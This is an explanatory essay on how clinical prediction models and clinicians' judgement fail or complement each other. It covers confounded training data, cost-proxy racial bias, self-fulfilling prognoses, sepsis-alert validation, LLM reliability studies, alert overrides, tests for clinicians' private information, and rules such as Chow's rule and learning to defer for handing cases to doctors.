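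Agniel and colleagues studied one kind of test at a time with fairly simple models, so their figure of 118 out of 174 does not show how much a modern system relies on timing. However, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers still list testing on suspicion, and more frequent testing of sicker patients, among the main biases in their data.

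### Treatment that hides risk

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the project's algorithms produced readable rules, including one that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that this pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

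Suppose that 15% of patients with asthma and pneumonia would die with ordinary care, but only 8% die in intensive care. If nearly all of them go to intensive care, and 11% of other pneumonia patients die, asthma will look protective. The 8% accurately predicts what happens to such patients under the care they have been getting. But a doctor deciding whether to change that care needs to know what would happen if the patient went home. This is hard to learn from the records because hardly any patients with asthma were sent home.

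The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one of its datasets, one reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted findings. The team still chose logistic regression because, although they could have corrected a neural network for asthma, they couldn't find out what similar mistakes it had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive unusually intensive care and so look safe to send home.

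Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the other dataset with a method that graphs the effect of each finding. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected the same cause. A system with this flaw could rate the 78-year-old woman as being at lower risk because she has COPD. Someone who knows how hospitals treat these patients can remove or redraw the misleading graph. The readable model reached an AUROC of 0.857, slightly above the other methods they tried, so on these data they did not have to give up accuracy for readability.

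The asthma error is a good argument for having clinicians inspect a model before anyone uses it, but a weaker one for relying on them to catch errors one patient at a time. A doctor who sees only the final score for a patient with asthma may think it is a bit low without realising that the model is wrong about asthma in general.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

A model can also predict the wrong thing accurately. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Need is hard to measure, whereas insurers record medical costs in detail, so the software predicted each patient's costs for the following year instead.

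The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The scores were well calibrated as predictions of cost for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients whose scores just qualified them for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination had kept Black patients from getting as much care. Because less was spent on them, the software scored them as if they were healthier, although race was not among its inputs.

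The effect on who got help was large. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only what each model predicted. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted cost and 26.7% Black when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

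Doctors had a chance to correct the problem. For patients above the 55th percentile of risk, the software prompted the primary care doctor to consider enrolment and supplied background from the patient's records. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have given 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so these numbers don't reflect the doctors' judgement alone. The doctors might have missed the bias because each saw only a few patients, whose scores looked plausible. It became visible only when researchers compared thousands of patients.

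### Predictions that change the outcome

When doctors act on a prediction, they change the outcomes later used to check it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who were benefiting from it.

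This example uses invented numbers to show what happens to the model's measured accuracy. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and radiotherapy does not affect six-month survival when the tumour grows slowly.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
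| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUROC improves because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would think the new policy was working.

Checking calibration would show that something had changed, since the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But it would not show whether the change was good. If a model predicts a 30% risk of heart attack and doctors respond with drugs that halve that risk, its predictions will also turn out wrong, even though the patients are better off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for making decisions, because the outcomes have not changed.

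Their proofs cover a simplified case, with one yes-or-no characteristic and an earlier policy of treating everybody or nobody. Real hospitals are more complicated, so it is hard to know how often such harmful models are in use. The danger is most serious when doctors limit treatment because a prognosis is poor. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss patients in a coma whose doctors predict a poor outcome and withdraw life support. The patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction, even if the patient could have recovered. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model gives people with a stem-cell transplant and severe lung failure less than a 10% chance of survival, and doctors stop offering them ECMO as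 a result, their survival may get worse. The hospital will also collect no evidence that ECMO might help them as the technology improves.

To find out whether such a model helps, researchers need to compare patients' outcomes with and without it, preferably in a randomised trial, because more measurements of its accuracy will not answer that question.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a result

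A result that is correct for the patients who supplied the data can still be misleading for the patient being treated. The simplest reason is that the condition may be more or less common among those patients than in the population the treated patient comes from.

Any model's flags are correct less often where the disease is rarer, as with the Michigan model's pneumonia flags. If a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, its flags are correct 67% of the time where 20% of patients have the disease, but only 14% of the time where 2% have it.

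A doctor can quickly work out the probability of disease after a flag from the odds before it. The model flags 80% of people with the disease and 10% of those without it, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 8. At 20% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. At 2% prevalence, they rise from 1 to 49 to 8 to 49, or 14%. If the doctor has good reason to think the disease was more likely than average in this patient before the flag, her estimate after it should be higher too, unless the model already uses the same information.

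### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic released a warning model that calculates a sepsis risk score from data in the electronic record, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model on patients admitted to their hospital. At a standard alert threshold, it missed two out of three patients who developed sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%), and about seven out of eight alerts were false (a positive predictive value of 12%). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites these figures as a reason for testing the model in emergency departments too. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical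 Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

One possible reason for the poor results is that the first version used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection, so an alert based on the order may come too late to help.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which fixed some of these problems and lets each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, with the first version running in the background. The second version did better at every site, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. To compare sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so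 that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, had the highest AUROC and specificity, but its alerts were right less often than those in Oregon because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. If sepsis were as common there as in Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would be right instead of a fifth. The threshold scores also differ a great deal between hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases, or raise many more false alarms, than it expected.

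Even the improved model's alerts are wrong 74% to 87% of the time at this threshold, depending on the site. Because missing sepsis can be fatal, that may be acceptable when an alert only prompts a nurse to look at the patient, but it would be unacceptable if every alert led to treatment. The model did give useful warning in some cases, with the median alert among the sepsis patients it flagged coming 1.4 to 7.1 hours (depending on the site) before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate blood test or a culture.

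Two limits affect how hospitals should read the results. Following Epic's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, and these patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases. Clinicians also saw the new model's alerts during the study, and the definition of sepsis depended partly on whether they ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could have prompted the orders that made a patient count as a sepsis case. However, sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years, so this effect was probably not large.

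Wong and colleagues conclude that hospitals should test the model on their own patients and suppress repeated alerts. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the model's second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Which patients are similar enough?

A probability always describes a group, and any patient belongs to many groups. The 78-year-old woman is an emergency patient with respiratory failure, a woman over 75, and perhaps a person with both COPD and a fever. The share of people with pneumonia will differ across these groups, and all the figures can be correct.

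A narrower group of similar patients seems more relevant, but it contains fewer people, so its estimates are less precise. If 30% of 10,000 similar patients had pneumonia, the margin of error (for 95% confidence) is about one percentage point either way. With only 20 similar patients, it is about 20 points. Even huge databases run out of similar patients as more characteristics are matched. Ten yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into 1,024 types, and 29 give more than 500 million, which exceeds the 320 million patient datasets behind Epic's tool for finding "lookalike" patients. Machine-learning models can still make predictions when there are few similar patients, but they rely on the assumption that the effects of characteristics combine in fairly regular ways, which is hardest to check for people with unusual combinations.

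Showing which treatments similar patients received, and how those patients did, can also mislead, because doctors had reasons for choosing those treatments. If they gave a drug mostly to people who were already recovering, the drug will look better than it is, just as intensive care made asthma look harmless.

Randomised trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets the treatment. But they often exclude people like the 78-year-old woman. *Eligibility Criteria of Randomized Controlled Trials Published in High-Impact General Medical Journals* (Van Spall, Toren and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 283 trials and found that 81% excluded people for common medical conditions and 38.5% excluded older adults. The treatment may still work for the patients a trial left out. If a drug cuts deaths by a fifth for everyone, it saves 2 lives per 100 patients when 10% would otherwise die, and 8 per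 100 when 40% would. Older and sicker patients could then gain the most, although they may also suffer more side effects. The doctor needs a specific reason to think the treatment would work differently in her patient, and a general difference from the trial's participants is a weak one.

Having several illnesses is often such a reason, because guidelines mostly deal with one disease at a time. *Clinical Practice Guidelines and Quality of Care for Older Patients With Multiple Comorbid Diseases* (Boyd, Darer and colleagues, 2005) applied the relevant guidelines to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with COPD, diabetes, osteoporosis, high blood pressure and osteoarthritis. She would have been taking 12 medications, some of which could interact with each other or make another of her conditions worse. Similarly, if the woman with respiratory failure also has diabetes, steroids for her COPD can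 raise her blood sugar. A system that recommends the right treatment for each disease separately can still recommend a bad combination, and a clinician has to decide which problem matters most.

### Language models and unreliable sources

Unlike a single-disease guideline, an LLM can take many illnesses into account in one answer, but it also draws on sources that disagree. For example, American cardiology guidelines set the threshold for high blood pressure at 130/80 and European ones set it at 140/90, so a patient at 134/84 has the condition only under the American guidelines. If the answer depends on which guideline the model used, the clinician needs to see which one it was.

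Some sources are no longer valid. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports that Weikuan Gu of the University of Tennessee and his team asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. This was a small test of a model that is now old, and a current system that checks for retractions may do much better. Retracted papers are easier to identify than outdated ones, because journals announce retractions but usually nobody marks each older article that a new guideline has made obsolete.

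False information can also come from the patient's own record. In *Multi-model assurance analysis*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six LLMs 300 short written cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, sign or disease. Depending on the model and instructions, the LLMs repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of their answers. An instruction designed to reduce such errors lowered the average from 66% to 44%. These models are out of date, and the researchers planted the errors. But a mistaken entry in a real chart would usually name a real disease, which makes it harder to spot than an invented one. An LLM that summarises a copied error in fluent prose may make it more convincing to the next doctor.

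### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians often ignore irrelevant advice. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) examined 157,483 prescription alerts and found that clinicians overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers reviewed the patients' charts for a sample of 600 overrides and judged that 53% were appropriate.

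The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of alert. Clinicians overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about drugs that may be unsuitable for a patient's kidneys. The reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. If the sample was typical, clinicians wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts.

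An override rate alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the software or the clinician is at fault. Allergy alerts often rely on poor data. A patient's allergy list may include an upset stomach from years ago, and a clinician who asks about it can safely prescribe the drug. Kidney alerts usually rely on a recent blood test and a known effect of the drug. The clinicians in this study dismissed both kinds about equally often, although the kidney alerts deserved far more attention.

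## What do clinicians know that the record does not contain?

Clinicians learn many facts that the software lacks, such as that an old allergy entry refers to an upset stomach. The doctor treating the 78-year-old woman can see that she is grey and sweating, and may remember that yesterday she could finish a sentence without stopping for breath. She may say she is fine in a voice that suggests she isn't. Her daughter may mention that she lives alone up three flights of stairs and has been skipping her diuretics because they keep her awake. The doctor may also doubt parts of the record, such as a "history of heart failure" that nobody can trace to a test.

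These facts are a good reason to leave a decision to someone who has met the patient, provided that clinicians notice them and use them well. Comparing the overall accuracy of doctors and algorithms cannot show whether clinicians do so. A doctor may have useful information that a formula lacks and still do worse, because she uses the recorded information less consistently.

### Swapping decisions between matched patients

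Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test that can detect such information even when the doctors are less accurate than the algorithm. It works like this:

1. Find pairs of patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, swap the doctors' decisions, so that each patient gets the decision made about the other.
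3. Count how many decisions in the altered dataset are wrong, given what actually happened to each patient.
4. Repeat the coin tosses and the count 1,000 times, and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

An algorithm that has only the recorded features must treat two patients with identical features alike. If the doctors also had no other useful information, which of the two they admitted to hospital would be a matter of luck, and swapping their decisions would make no difference on average. If the real decisions beat nearly all the swapped ones, the doctors must have been using relevant information that those features don't contain. The null hypothesis of this test is that decisions and outcomes are independent once the features are known.

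The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments with acute bleeding in the gut. Emergency physicians had to decide whether to admit each patient. The usual aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which runs from 0 to 23 and uses nine facts: blood pressure, pulse, two blood tests, sex, and whether the patient has black stools, has fainted, has heart failure or has liver disease. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

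An admission counted as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. A discharge counted as wrong if the patient died or came back bleeding within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these outcomes. The researchers compared the physicians' decisions with simple rules based on the score.

| Who is admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
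|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' choice | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score did at least as well as the physicians. A cut-off of 1 would have avoided some unnecessary admissions at almost the same sensitivity. (The cut-off of 7 has the highest accuracy but would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed the hospital.)

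The matched pairs nevertheless showed that the physicians knew something the score's inputs did not include. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical score inputs. In most pairs, the physicians had made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome, so swapping the decisions would not have changed how well they matched the outcomes. In the remaining 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. The physicians had admitted the patient with the bad outcome in 42 of the 44. If they had chosen at random within pairs, they would have had about a one in 18 billion chance of doing so well.

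However, random swapping would add only 40 errors on average among these 2,000 patients, so the extra information improved the physicians' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. They may have known more than this suggests, since a yes-or-no decision reveals little of what a doctor thinks, especially when the answer is yes for 86% of patients.

There are also two reasons for caution about what the physicians knew. First, the paired patients matched on the score's nine inputs, but the rest of their records could still differ. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely but are not part of the score. A doctor can ask about them, but a program that reads the medication list could often find them too. Second, the decision to admit a patient can help determine the outcome used to judge that decision. Specialists give urgent treatment to patients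 in hospital, so a patient whose bleeding stopped at home counts as correctly discharged, even if a specialist would have treated the same bleeding on a ward. This could make the physicians look better informed than they were.

### Patients whom an algorithm cannot tell apart

Matching patients exactly on the nine inputs divided 2,893 of the bleeding patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore looked for larger groups within which no algorithm of a chosen kind can usefully distinguish the patients. In such a group, the covariance between any of these algorithms' predictions and the outcomes, which measures how far the two rise and fall together, has to be close to zero. If a doctor's judgement still has a covariance *c* with the outcomes in that group, a simple formula based on her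 judgement will have a mean squared error at least about 4*c*² lower than that of any of those algorithms. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened.

Suppose an algorithm cannot tell 100 patients apart, and 50 of them need admission. The best it can do is give each patient a 50% chance, for a mean squared error of 0.25. A doctor picks out 50 patients, of whom 30 need admission. A formula that gives her picks a 60% chance and the others a 40% chance has an error of 0.24. The covariance *c* between her picks and the need for admission is 0.05, and the improvement of 0.01 equals 4*c*². Because the improvement depends on the square of *c*, a doctor can have real information that barely improves the predictions.

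Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) found roughly this in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, when they went back to the bleeding patients. They sorted the patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide any further. The physicians' decisions still carried information within these groups, but adding them to the predictions lowered the error only from 0.144 to 0.136 in 724 test patients, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians added the most in one of the seven groups. A rule that left only that group to them would have automated 86% of decisions and cut the admission rate among patients who did not need the hospital from 77% to 54%, but its sensitivity would have been 97.4%, below the 99% that guidelines expect.

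The other 2024 experiment used eight algorithms and three radiologists to check 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. The majority vote of five other radiologists set the correct answers. Overall, the algorithms and the radiologists did about equally well. But all eight algorithms classified the same 148 images as positive. The published rates imply that 106 of these patients had atelectasis and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, so she made one fewer mistake than the algorithms did. The radiologists' lead looks larger on the correlation measure that Alur and colleagues use, which is zero when every image is classified as positive.

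Compared with the bleeding study, this is also weaker evidence that clinicians know things the record does not contain, because the radiologists saw only the X-rays. They found something in the images that these eight algorithms missed, and a better algorithm might learn to find it.

### Gut feelings about sick children

Doctors sometimes sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied this in 3,890 children who saw a primary care doctor in Flanders, Belgium. The doctors noted their clinical assessment and whether they felt something was wrong. They judged 3,369 not to be seriously ill, and six of those later went into hospital with a serious infection.

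According to Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, acting on gut feeling would have caught two of those six children and raised 44 false alarms. So among the children who seemed well on examination, about 1 in 23 of those who worried the doctor had a serious infection, compared with about 1 in 830 of the others. For such a dangerous condition, 44 extra checks seems reasonable. But the estimate depends on two children, and doctors had no such feeling about the other four.

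Doctors' gut feeling that something was wrong was often a response to things they could have written down. An especially strong trigger was a parent saying that this illness was unlike any their child had had before. Drowsiness and unusual breathing also contributed. Software could use these facts if somebody entered them, and it can even use the gut feeling itself. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that largely rules out serious infection if the clinician has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child has no breathlessness, no temperature above 39.5°C and, if aged between 1 and 2½, no diarrhoea. Its sensitivity is 97% and its specificity 87%.

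Later studies were less favourable. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* reports on a large study of children with coughs and other respiratory infections. More experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often, and those feelings strongly influenced who got antibiotics or went to hospital the same day. Yet once the researchers accounted for the children's other symptoms and signs, they found no strong evidence that gut feeling predicted who would get worse. The feeling may have mostly summed up what clinicians had already recorded, or treatment may have stopped the children who worried clinicians from getting worse.

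*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling in recognition of serious bacterial infections* found that clinicians' feeling of alarm had limited value, particularly among trainees. A feeling of reassurance was more useful because it predicted that a child had no serious bacterial infection.

### Models that learn from doctors' suspicions

Some of what a clinician suspects does reach the record, through which tests she orders and when. An order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, suggests that she suspected a heart attack, even before the result comes back.

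In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (2021), Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues asked how well a model could predict outcomes from clinicians' orders alone. They used billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 US hospitals. The records listed the tests, drugs and procedures each patient received on the first day, and basic details such as age, but contained no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers then compared their models with published ones that had used the full electronic record.

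| Outcome | AUROC, first-day bills | AUROC, full record |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The models based on bills came fairly close, even though some had very little data. For a patient admitted at 11:30 pm, the first day's bill covers half an hour. The comparison is rough because the published models came from two hospitals with different patients. Bills also reflect more than doctors' suspicions, since a ventilator charge, for example, shows that the patient could not breathe well enough alone. Still, a model that uses the full record and does no better than the bill-based models may give doctors little information that they had not already worked out.

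If a model's accuracy depends on a doctor having examined the patient and ordered the right tests, the model cannot replace that doctor and stay as accurate. It can also mislead her. Suppose she orders a test because she suspects a blood clot in the lung, and the result is normal. A model that has learned to treat the order itself as a sign of risk may still give a high estimate. She could take this as independent evidence and order more tests, when the estimate only reflects her earlier suspicion.

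Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest a better use for this kind of model. If a model based on a doctor's actions gives a low risk and a model that reads the scan gives a high one, the doctor's assessment probably differs from the scan model's. One of the two may be wrong, so someone should look at the scan again.

### Errors in testing for heart attacks

When a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk differs from a model's, the doctor may have information that the model lacks, or she may be wrong. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, tried to distinguish these two cases for emergency patients who might be having a heart attack. They built a model that estimated each patient's risk and compared its estimates with the doctors' decisions about whom to test.

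The doctors tested patients with a predictably low risk, who did not benefit. They also left patients with a predictably high risk untested, and some of those patients went on to have serious heart problems or die. Financial incentives to do more tests could explain the overtesting but not easily the undertesting. The researchers suggest that the doctors used too simple a picture of risk and gave too much weight to striking symptoms such as chest pain. Being at the bedside may make this worse, since a patient clutching his chest makes a stronger impression than a list of risk factors.

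Researchers have test results only for the patients whom doctors chose to test. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of a blocked artery. The doctor tests 50 of them, and 10 have a blockage. She doesn't test the other 50 because their pain started while they were lifting furniture and pressing on the area hurts. The model doesn't take either fact into account. Applying the 20% figure to the untested patients would suggest that she missed 10 blockages. The true number might be one, but nobody can check without test results for those patients.

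To address this problem, Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what later happened to the untested patients, and found the deaths and other serious events. They also compared emergency shifts on which doctors tested many patients with shifts on which they tested far fewer. Patients do not choose their shift, so patients on the two kinds of shift should be similar on average. If doctors had good private reasons for leaving high-risk patients untested, testing more of them should not help. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that this comparison confirmed the errors. It is stronger evidence than the disagreement between the doctors and the model alone, but it shows a pattern across many patients and cannot identify which individual decisions were wrong.

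These findings are compatible with those from the bleeding patients. Doctors can know useful things that the record lacks and still weigh the recorded facts badly. In that case it would be better to give the software the doctor's extra fact than to choose between the doctor and the software. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an invented case in which two yes-or-no facts together determine which of four answers is right. The software has one fact and the clinician has the other. Each can narrow the answer to two possibilities and will be right half the time, so no way of dividing the cases between them can be right more than half the time. If the software can request the missing fact from the clinician, it is right every time.

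### Circumstances that doctors miss

Doctors can supply a fact missing from the record only if they have learned it. In *Contextual Errors and Failures in Individualizing Patient Care*, Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues (2010) tested whether doctors learn such facts by sending actors posing as patients to 111 internal medicine physicians, for about 400 visits in all. The physicians had agreed to take part but did not know which patients were actors.

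The actors dropped hints during the visit. In one case, a man whose asthma had got worse mentioned that he had lost his job. A doctor who asked about this would learn that he could no longer afford his inhaler and needed a cheaper one, but a doctor who didn't ask might prescribe a higher dose of a drug he wasn't taking. The physicians followed up 51% of the hints about a patient's circumstances and 63% of the hints about a medical complication. They produced a plan without errors in 73% of the straightforward visits, 38% of those with a medical complication and 22% of those in which the patient's circumstances should have changed the plan.

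The physicians were meeting these patients for the first time, and a family doctor who had known the man for years might already have heard about the job. But many decisions in hospitals and emergency departments involve doctors and patients who have not met before. A hospital that leaves a decision to doctors because they understand the patient's life should check that they ask about it. Software can prompt doctors to ask, or ask the patient directly.

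### When experience makes intuition reliable

*Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 evaluations of how the quality of care varies with doctors' years in practice. In 32 of them, doctors who had practised longer did worse on every measure, and in 13 more they did worse on some measures. Only two evaluations found that doctors who had practised longer did consistently better on any measure.

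Most of these evaluations measured knowledge or adherence to current guidelines, which puts doctors who trained decades earlier at a disadvantage. They provide little evidence on whether an older doctor is better at recognising from the doorway that a patient is about to collapse. The review is good evidence against using years in practice as a general measure of good judgement, but much weaker evidence that experience doesn't help with any particular task.

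The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for studying errors in judgement, and Gary Klein, also a psychologist, for studying experts such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces reliable intuition under two conditions. The situation must contain regular patterns, so that the signs a person notices are linked to particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those patterns. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, because people can feel just as sure when neither condition holds. One of their examples of skill is nurses in intensive care for newborns, who could recognise an infection in a premature baby before blood tests detected it.

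A doctor can meet these conditions for one decision but not for another. When she adjusts the 78-year-old woman's oxygen, she sees within minutes whether it has helped, and she does this for many patients every week. But after sending home a patient with a bleeding gut, she may never hear what happened next, particularly if the patient goes to a different hospital.

Serious infections in children are hard to learn about because they are rare. The Hospitalist reports that 21 of the 3,890 children in the Flanders study, or about one in 185, went into hospital. Van den Bruel told the University of Oxford that vaccination has left doctors with less experience of these infections. A family doctor may therefore go for months without seeing a case, and may not find out about one she missed. Clinics and hospitals could help by routinely telling doctors what happened to the patients they sent home.

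## How can a system work out which cases to hand over?

Doctors and software often make mistakes on different patients, so a hospital could make fewer mistakes by sending each case to whichever is more likely to be right. But somebody has to choose before anyone knows the correct answer. A doctor could choose by looking at every case first, but then the software would hardly save her any time. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that the software can apply by itself.

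### Chow's rule

In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out an early rule for when a machine that reads printed characters should abstain and leave a character to a clerk. Handing over a smudged character is a loss, but a smaller one than misreading it. Chow's rule is to abstain when the chance of error exceeds the loss from abstaining divided by the loss from an error. If checking a case by hand is a tenth as bad as an error, the machine should abstain whenever its best answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong.

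Medical errors are not all equally bad, but the same reasoning works. Suppose that missing a pneumonia is ten times as bad as giving unnecessary antibiotics, and that passing the case to a doctor costs half as much as the unnecessary antibiotics. If *p* is the probability of pneumonia, the expected costs are:

- 10*p* for answering "no pneumonia"
- 1 − *p* for answering "pneumonia"
- 0.5 for abstaining

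Answering "no" is cheapest when *p* is below 5%, and answering "yes" is cheapest when *p* is above 50%. Between those values, the software should abstain. (How bad each error is can depend on the patient's own values, but these rules need a fixed number.)

The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated. If a model predicts a 3% chance of pneumonia for a group of patients but 8% of them have it, the model will clear people it should have passed to a doctor.

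Even with perfect calibration, Chow's rule has the weakness of treating every abstention as equally bad. This may be reasonable for smudged characters if the clerk can read nearly all of them. But many cases that are difficult for the software are also difficult for clinicians. Suppose an X-ray is blurred because the patient couldn't hold her breath, and the model has a 30% chance of getting it wrong while the radiologist has a 35% chance. Handing it over takes up the radiologist's time and makes an error more likely. Conversely, a model with an 8% chance of error would keep a case under the 10% rule, even if radiologists get such cases wrong only 1% of the time. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, point out that rules for abstaining ignore how accurate the human expert is.

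### Learning to defer

In 2018, David Madras and colleagues proposed training software on clinicians' past decisions as well as on the correct answers, so that it could take clinicians' strengths and weaknesses into account. They called this learning to defer. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag followed in 2020 with a training method that, given enough data, is guaranteed to find the best rule. The goal is to minimise the average loss of the whole arrangement:

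L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · ℓ(h(x), y) + r(x) · (ℓ(m, y) + c) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- x is everything the software can see about a case.
- y is the correct answer.
- h(x) is the model's answer.
- m is the clinician's answer.
- r(x) is 1 if the software hands the case over and 0 if it doesn't.
- ℓ is the loss from an answer. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.
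- c is the cost of the clinician's time, on the same scale as the loss.
- E means the average over all cases.

For any one case, r(x) switches off one half of the formula. If the software keeps the case, only the model's loss counts, and if it hands the case over, only the clinician's loss and the cost of her time count. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule that minimises the average loss when c is zero. With the cost of time included, the software should hand a case over when

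P(clinician wrong | x) + c < P(model wrong | x)

where P(… | x) is the probability among cases that look like this one to the software. The software should therefore keep the blurred X-ray, because 35% is already more than 30%. It should hand over the case where the errors are 8% and 1%, as long as the radiologist's time costs less than 7% of an error.

The clinician may know things that are not in the record, such as how the patient looks. The software only needs data on how often clinicians have been right about cases with similar records, not the extra information itself.

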